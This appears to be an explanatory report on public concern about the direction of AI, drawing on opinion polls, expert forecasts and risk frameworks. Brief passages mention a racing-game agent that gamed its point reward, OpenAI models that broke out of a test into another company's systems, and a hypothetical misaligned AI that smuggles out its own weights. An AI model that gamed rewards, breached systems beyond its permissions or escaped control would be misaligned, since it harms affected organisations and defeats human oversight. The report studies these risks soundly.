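# Public Concern About the Direction of AI Development: Whether It Is Warranted and What Should Follow From It

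## The different things people mean when they worry about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people ordinarily do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming or recognising a face. Public concern about its direction has grown along with its abilities. Some people fear for their jobs or their savings. Others fear that machines will escape human control, and others object mainly to who is making the decisions. People usually raise these worries together in public argument, though they differ in almost every way that matters for judging them.

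### What frontier AI is and why companies race to build it

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls systems "general-purpose" if they can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. A handful of companies build frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Several Chinese firms are some months behind.

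A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, rather than writing its rules by hand. With text, the network mostly has to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time it gets one wrong. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

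Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers may then connect the model to tools such as a web browser. A model that plans and acts through such tools with little supervision is called an AI agent.

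Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they do not choose an AI system's behaviour directly, and they still understand its inner workings poorly. The rewards also only approximate what developers want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a program that researchers trained on a racing game. They rewarded it for collecting points, expecting it to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish. This is called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

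AI companies are hurrying in large part because of money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times). They also compete with each other and with Chinese firms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has talked up a potential market of $30 trillion.

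Company leaders who fear a catastrophe have reasons besides greed to keep building AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes them as stuck in a collective action problem, where everyone would do better if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. Musk has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race to superintelligence (hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would go on without him. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build the technology may hand it to authoritarian powers.

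Governments think in the same terms. President Donald Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes him alongside a mathematical model of a two-player race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some cases both rivals would rather pause, but each fears that the other will not. Believing that the winner takes everything narrows the range of cases in which an agreement is rational more than any other factor does.

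### Four questions that separate one worry from another

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found people using the same word for quite different problems. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and "AI risk" is even vaguer.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter and the best known on the subject, combines several different worries about AI. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Its central passage lists propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us and loss of control of civilisation. A reader could easily accept one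 of these worries and dismiss another. The letter also requests measures ranging from watermarks on synthetic media to institutions for coping with economic disruption, which implies that no single measure would address every worry.

Worries about AI can be divided into near-term harms, which are already happening or need no large advance in capability, and long-run risks, which depend on AI much more capable than today's. The term "long-run" may be misleading, because the division is by capability and such AI could arrive soon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind safety plan by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

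Then there is the cause. Shah and colleagues distinguish four:

- Misuse: a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, as when a hacker has it attack a power station.
- Mistake, or malfunction: the system causes harm without "knowing" it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs repair.
- Misalignment: the system causes harm that it "knows" its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues use the word loosely enough to cover a bias that a model has merely absorbed in training.
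- Structural risk: the harm comes out of the dealings between many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or repairing one system would not have prevented it.

These causes can combine. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its weights. Labels also differ between documents. Bengio and colleagues file loss of control under "malfunctions", while Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment. Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest unclear or arising between the two. These percentages are based on how experts describe risks and don't measure how often the harms occur.

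Worries about AI also differ in whether anyone could reverse the harm. A user can correct a chatbot's error, but a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them for download. Loss of control is among the hardest harms to reverse. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, both of which are irreversible by definition.

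Finally, people have observed some harms and only infer others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Even for observed harms, measurement can lag. The use of AI in scams is well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe it is remain scarce. Inference can be more than guesswork, as when engineers work out what load would bring down a bridge without bringing it down. Concerns that began as inference can also gain observed evidence. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* traces the change of mood in 2026 partly to incidents in which existing models behaved unexpectedly on real computer systems, after years of argument about hypothetical cases. Still, nobody has observed an AI system that people permanently failed to stop.

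Society handles most dangers by waiting for some harm, studying it and writing rules. Shah and colleagues point out that this cannot work for the most severe harms, because waiting for evidence would mean allowing damage that may be impossible to reverse.

### The complaint about who decides

One concern about AI is about the process of developing it and is distinct from any prediction about outcomes. Even if frontier AI turns out well for everybody, a person could still object that a few private companies took a large gamble with other people's lives without asking them, much as passengers may object to a driver who ran every red light but got them home safely.

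Some people worry about who gets to make decisions about AI. The 2023 pause letter demanded that such decisions not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic, objected to private companies making decisions with consequences far beyond their own businesses. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere about the dangers, but argues that sincerity does not entitle an industry to write its own rules.

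*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) contrasts South Korea's national vision for nuclear energy, which was defined by a publicly accountable state, with today's visions of AI, which chief executives of private firms set out in essays. This somewhat overstates the state's accountability, since South Korea built its first reactors under an authoritarian government. But citizens can at least hope to make a state answerable to them, which they cannot hope to do with a foreign company.

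A statement launched by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 separates concern about outcomes from concern about process. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Even proof of safety would not be enough without public support. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories did not entirely agree on whether the statement called for a ban. One wrote in Asia Times that it was a global ban rather than a temporary pause, while Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban in the usual sense,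 only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The concern that AI is being developed without public consent depends on there being a serious chance of a bad outcome, though not on that outcome occurring. The public never voted on the motor car or the internet either, and hundreds of millions of people use AI by choice. These are good replies to a general demand for consent to new technology. They work less well for AI because its users cannot consent on behalf of people who don't use it, and those people have more reason to object the greater the risk. If the catastrophic risks are negligible, only the familiar complaint about corporate power remains.

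### Three worries, sorted

People use the term "AI risk" for an office worker losing a job to software, a criminal copying a young woman's voice from a video clip and phoning her parents for money, and an AI system becoming impossible for anyone to switch off.

| | A lost job | A cloned-voice fraud | An AI nobody can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| When would it come? | Partly now; mass job losses would probably need more capable AI | Now | Later, though perhaps within a few years |
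| What causes it? | Structural pressure: employers compete to cut costs | Misuse | Misalignment, made likelier by racing |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often, for an economy; not always, for the worker | Sometimes the bank recovers the money | No, or only at enormous cost |
| Observed or inferred? | Early signs observed; mass unemployment inferred | Observed, but poorly counted | Inferred from theory, experiments and lesser incidents |
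| Did those at risk agree to it? | Workers seldom have a say | No, and some victims never use AI | No one has asked the public at large |

Only the worry about an AI that nobody can switch off is about software going wrong. The voice-cloning program does what the criminal wants, and the program that replaces the office worker is a threat because it does the job well. Solving misalignment would not stop the fraud, and it might speed up the job losses, since employers would trust the software with more work.

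The jobs column also combines two worries. A person who says "AI is taking our jobs" may mean the modest effects that researchers have begun to detect or the enormous job losses that some of them forecast. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. These early signs do not settle whether enormous losses will follow, and economists dispute whether new jobs will make up for automated ones.

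### What makes a concern warranted

Warranted concern is concern whose object and strength fit the available evidence about how likely and how bad the harm is. It can miss in either direction. Shrugging at a fraud that is cheap, common and aimed at one's own parents is as unwarranted as losing sleep over a danger for which there is no evidence at all. And because the standard is the evidence available at the time, a worry can have been warranted even if the harm never arrives. (The process complaint needs evidence of another sort: who decides, who bears the risk and whether anyone asked them.)

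People often confuse the claims that a harm is likely, that worrying about it is reasonable, and that a particular action is justified. A patient whose lump has a one in twenty chance of being cancer probably does not have cancer, but she has good reason to worry. That does not mean she should have surgery immediately.

The second open statement of 2023 is almost pure worry in this sense. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented it in May of that year. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so a person could sign it while thinking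 extinction improbable or while opposing every restriction then proposed.

Amodei similarly signed, but he writes that pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, when the models were too weak to act coherently as agents. Studying their alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and he called for a slowdown. One objection to his argument is that the pause letter proposed using the time to develop shared safety protocols and new regulators, neither of which depended on having more capable models to study. Another is that his company stood to gain from carrying on. But a person can consistently believe that a danger is grave and that a given remedy is useless.

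Brookings, writing from a sceptical position in July 2025, separated how dangerous superintelligence would be from how likely it was. It granted that building a superintelligent system would be extremely risky while misalignment remains unsolved, but considered such a system remote. It therefore concluded that researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms while continuing to study misalignment. The structure of that argument is sound, but its estimate of likelihood now looks too low. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Fourteen months later, Amodei was describing AI's growing ability to build its own successors as the main driver of progress. Brookings had also said that protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence drew nearer, so its reasoning now supports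 doing more than it recommended then.

The question of how likely a catastrophe is also affects the question of what to do about it, and vice versa. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, and so rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, a forecast that catastrophe is unlikely may already assume that somebody takes precautions, in which case it is not a reason to skip them.

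### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the letter asking for a six-month pause.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 22 October 2025: The statement on superintelligence appears, with signatories who range, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports, from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon. More than 134,000 people eventually sign.
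- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies petition the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).
- September 2026: Coxon resigns, and on 12 September Amodei calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agree with him in public. Trump blames "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports.
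- November 2026: Amodei follows his essay with proposed principles for legislation.

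## What opinion polls show about public concern

About half of American adults say that AI worries them more than it excites them. The longest record comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation that has asked every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

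In 2021 only 37% had been more concerned. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The total has barely changed since, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that worded the question differently, because a single wording can mislead. All five used probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

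In every survey that Roser compared, more people were negative than positive about AI. The share who were positive depended heavily on whether the pollster offered a middle answer. Pew and the polling company Gallup each offered one, and each found only 9% positive. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos did not offer one when they polled 2,545 adults in October 2026. In that poll, 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many people evidently see both good and harm in AI, and lean towards harm when they have to choose.

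*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. The technology probably doesn't explain the difference, since people in most of those countries can use much the same AI models, but confidence in government might. In a KPMG study published in February 2023, 49% of Americans, 47% of Japanese and 45% of Britons had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 86% of people in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). Those figures are old, though, and people in China may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the state.

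### Slowing AI down or stopping it

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly. Only 8% think it is developing too slowly, and about a quarter think the pace is right. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll on 24–28 September 2026. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

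Amodei's call for a slowdown, twelve days before AP-NORC's interviews began, probably made little difference to the results. Most people wanted a slower pace well before the heads of the AI companies asked for one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for a very similar question in February. In July 2023, 72% of the 1,001 voters in a YouGov poll preferred to slow AI down, though Axios notes that the think tank behind that poll favours a cautious approach to AI.

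It is harder to say how much slower people want AI development to go, because pollsters have offered different choices. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for the pace of development. Fox News asked respondents to weigh caution against competition with China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, asked about an immediate pause.

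| Poll | The choice | The answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, or "not sure" | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults, September 2026, in The Straits Times | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or silent |
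| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for what US companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety |
| Fox News, 1,001 voters, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |

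Support for a halt looks twice as large in the Future of Life Institute's poll as in Quinnipiac's. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an alternative, and people who would accept a pause often prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar attitude among 2,051 adults whom YouGov surveyed on 16–18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but they generally wanted to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down unless China does too.

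### Which worries come first

Most people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%), while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

Extinction comes last there, yet two weeks earlier Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". These results are compatible, since a person can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it.

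The ranking of concerns changes again when polls ask what the government should do. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. People can give high priority to preventing a danger they consider relatively unlikely.

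Most people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked directly, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News found the same order. The top concern in the ABC poll, hacking, doesn't separate the two, because respondents might have been thinking of a criminal with an AI tool or of the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July.

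Job loss ranks high on almost every list of concerns about AI, but people expect it mainly to happen to others. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 70% expected fewer jobs but only 30% feared for their own, TechSpot reports. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, though most thought it bad for society. People may simply be optimistic about themselves. But the two answers about jobs could also both be right, since losing three in ten jobs would put a country in serious trouble even if most workers kept theirs.

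### What a poll cannot establish

Poll respondents can say that AI should slow down without giving anything up. The ABC poll gives some indication of how strongly people feel, since 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and only 2% "extremely good". But it doesn't show what anyone would give up for a slowdown, such as a better medical treatment or a cheaper service.

Some of these opinions also appear to be loosely held. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, and by June 2026 Democrats were more concerned, by 56% to 49%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability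 to regulate AI. Both parties were looking at the same technology, so many people were probably guided by their feelings about Trump, who had returned to the White House and pushed for rapid AI development.

Concern about AI also doesn't necessarily decide votes. In the November 2026 midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. However, some who named the economy may have been thinking about AI and jobs, and data centers, the large collections of computers that run AI, were an issue in several races.

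Finally, a majority can be wrong. Respondents know a good deal about their own work and the scam calls they receive, so their answers are some evidence about near-term harms. They have no special knowledge of whether a future AI system could escape human control, so the fact that 73% are concerned about human survival is hardly evidence that it is in danger. The complaint that companies are developing AI without asking anyone raises a different question, whether the public agrees to what is being done, and a poll is about the most direct evidence available on that.

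### Whether concern comes from ignorance

Some evidence supports the common explanation that people fear AI because they don't understand it. A pollster interviewed in AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll* found that people with less education worried more about AI taking jobs, and advised the industry to "educate folks" about its benefits. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might explain this.

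However, concern has grown as Americans have become more familiar with AI, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year. Adults under 30 also grew more familiar with AI, and their opinion of it worsened fastest. The share of Americans who never use AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026.

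These trends don't prove the opposite, that knowledge increases fear. The share of people seeing more harm than good was already 40% in 2023, before it fell and rose again, so it has not simply risen or fallen as knowledge grew. People are also poor judges of how much they know, and a national trend cannot show whether the people who learned more are the ones who became more worried. da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* comes closer to comparing individuals. It reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates used AI the most and worried the most about losing work to it. That contradicts the pollster who found more worry among the less educated. Graduates may worry more simply because AI is better at their jobs than at other people's.

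Distrust seems to explain public concern about AI better than ignorance does. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup found that only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Trust in government is little higher. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 74% thought government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in AP-NORC's September survey 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Someone who understands how a chatbot works can still doubt the people in charge of it, and explaining the technology won't resolve that doubt.

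Distrust and concern may reinforce each other, and distrust of companies doesn't always lead people to want public control. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, slightly more than chose state governments (26%) or Congress (24%).

### Experiments on changing people's minds

To find out what makes people more or less concerned, researchers have to measure people's opinions before and after they hear something, or show different things to different groups.

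*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after, estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

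After the talk, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Those who had previously heard a little about the subject were the most easily persuaded, with 60% of the 15 raising their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who had read little, which is another small piece of evidence against the ignorance explanation.

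This was an unusual audience, though. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study also had no comparison group, and its co-author gave the talk. It shows that an hour of argument can move some willing listeners a little, at least immediately afterward.

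Critics often complain that describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", inflates people's fears and expectations. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They randomly assigned American volunteers from an online platform to read seven or eight pages about either chatbot models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. One version of the pages referred to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, the four groups had 718 participants in total.

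The human-like wording made almost no difference. On 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, the evidence favoured no effect, and on the thirteenth it was inconclusive. Exposure to such language over months might have a larger effect than a single session.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks instead. Afterwards they were clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they had become more afraid of losing control was inconclusive. Some of the change in confidence may come from the questions, because participants answered different ones about safety testing before and after reading. Even so, what a text claims about AI seems to matter more than whether it calls a program "smart".

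### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics commonly argue that attention is limited and extinction is a gripping story, so if readers and politicians give it their attention, they will have less for biased decisions, faked pornography and other harms that people already suffer. They add that the focus on extinction suits the technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical machine than the products they sell now.

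Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

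Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably reduce worry about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points. Only one result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

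In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, though about equal in impact. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues more generally that a person who worries about one danger from AI usually takes the others more seriously too. Hoes and Gilardi's results are too mixed to show that, but they are strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out other fears. Polls from the autumn of 2026 also count against that idea. By late September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, much of it about extinction. In October, Americans were still about twice as likely to see a high risk of hacking or mass job losses as a high risk of extinction.

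Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises when the message is about job loss, damaged relationships or mental health.

None of this settles whether concern about extinction distracts governments from AI's present harms. People can worry more about every risk at once, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats this as an open question and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can push documented harms out of view. Checking this would require going through the hearings, grants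 and laws of the past few years to see whether work on present harms shrank as work on extinction grew.

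## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers know more about the technology than most people who answer opinion polls, and forecasters at least have practice in quantifying uncertainty, so comparing their views with the public's can help show whether people who know more also worry more. Experts are more likely than the public to expect a serious AI accident, but they are also more hopeful about the technology as a whole.

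### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's core as 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, answer the same questions.

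In its ninth round of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would drive an event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median answer (half answered higher, half lower) of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

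Fifty deaths is a low threshold that a single train crash could meet, and even someone who finds talk of extinction absurd could accept these forecasts. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Experts thought that, if the event happens at all, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance it happens by 2031.

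The institute also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for slow AI progress up to 2030, which would leave AI as a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, after which AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
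|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the damage could become catastrophic, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. AI was also experts' main concern in the rapid-progress scenario, where the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI.

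Yet the same panel is fairly optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects that if AI progress is rapid, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050 and American life expectancy will reach 95 by 2100. If progress is slow, the forecasts are 1.65 million deaths and a life expectancy of 85.

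So experts seem to expect both more benefit and more harm from AI than the public does. Other surveys fit this pattern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In their own survey of 4,260 AI researchers, which University College London ran in mid-2024, only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public.

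Researchers have also been less eager than the public to slow AI development. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. Most American voters polled that summer preferred to slow AI down.

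Researchers may be hopeful about AI for reasons other than what they know about it. People who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it, and their income then depends on it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much.

### Which dangers specialists rank highest

LEAP's catastrophe question combines every danger from AI into one number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists to compare 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then may change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

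For each risk, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm it might cause within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level.

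AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest figure, at 21.5%, followed by deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks (21%), concentration of power (18%) and careless racing between developers (16.6%). Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, experts lowered the figure for dangerous capabilities to 12% and the one for racing to 7%, though no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

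The Delphi study's figures are probably too high. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance to an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance to one risk, out of 24, causing a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within a shorter period. The Delphi study also counted intangible harms and did not require a single event, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

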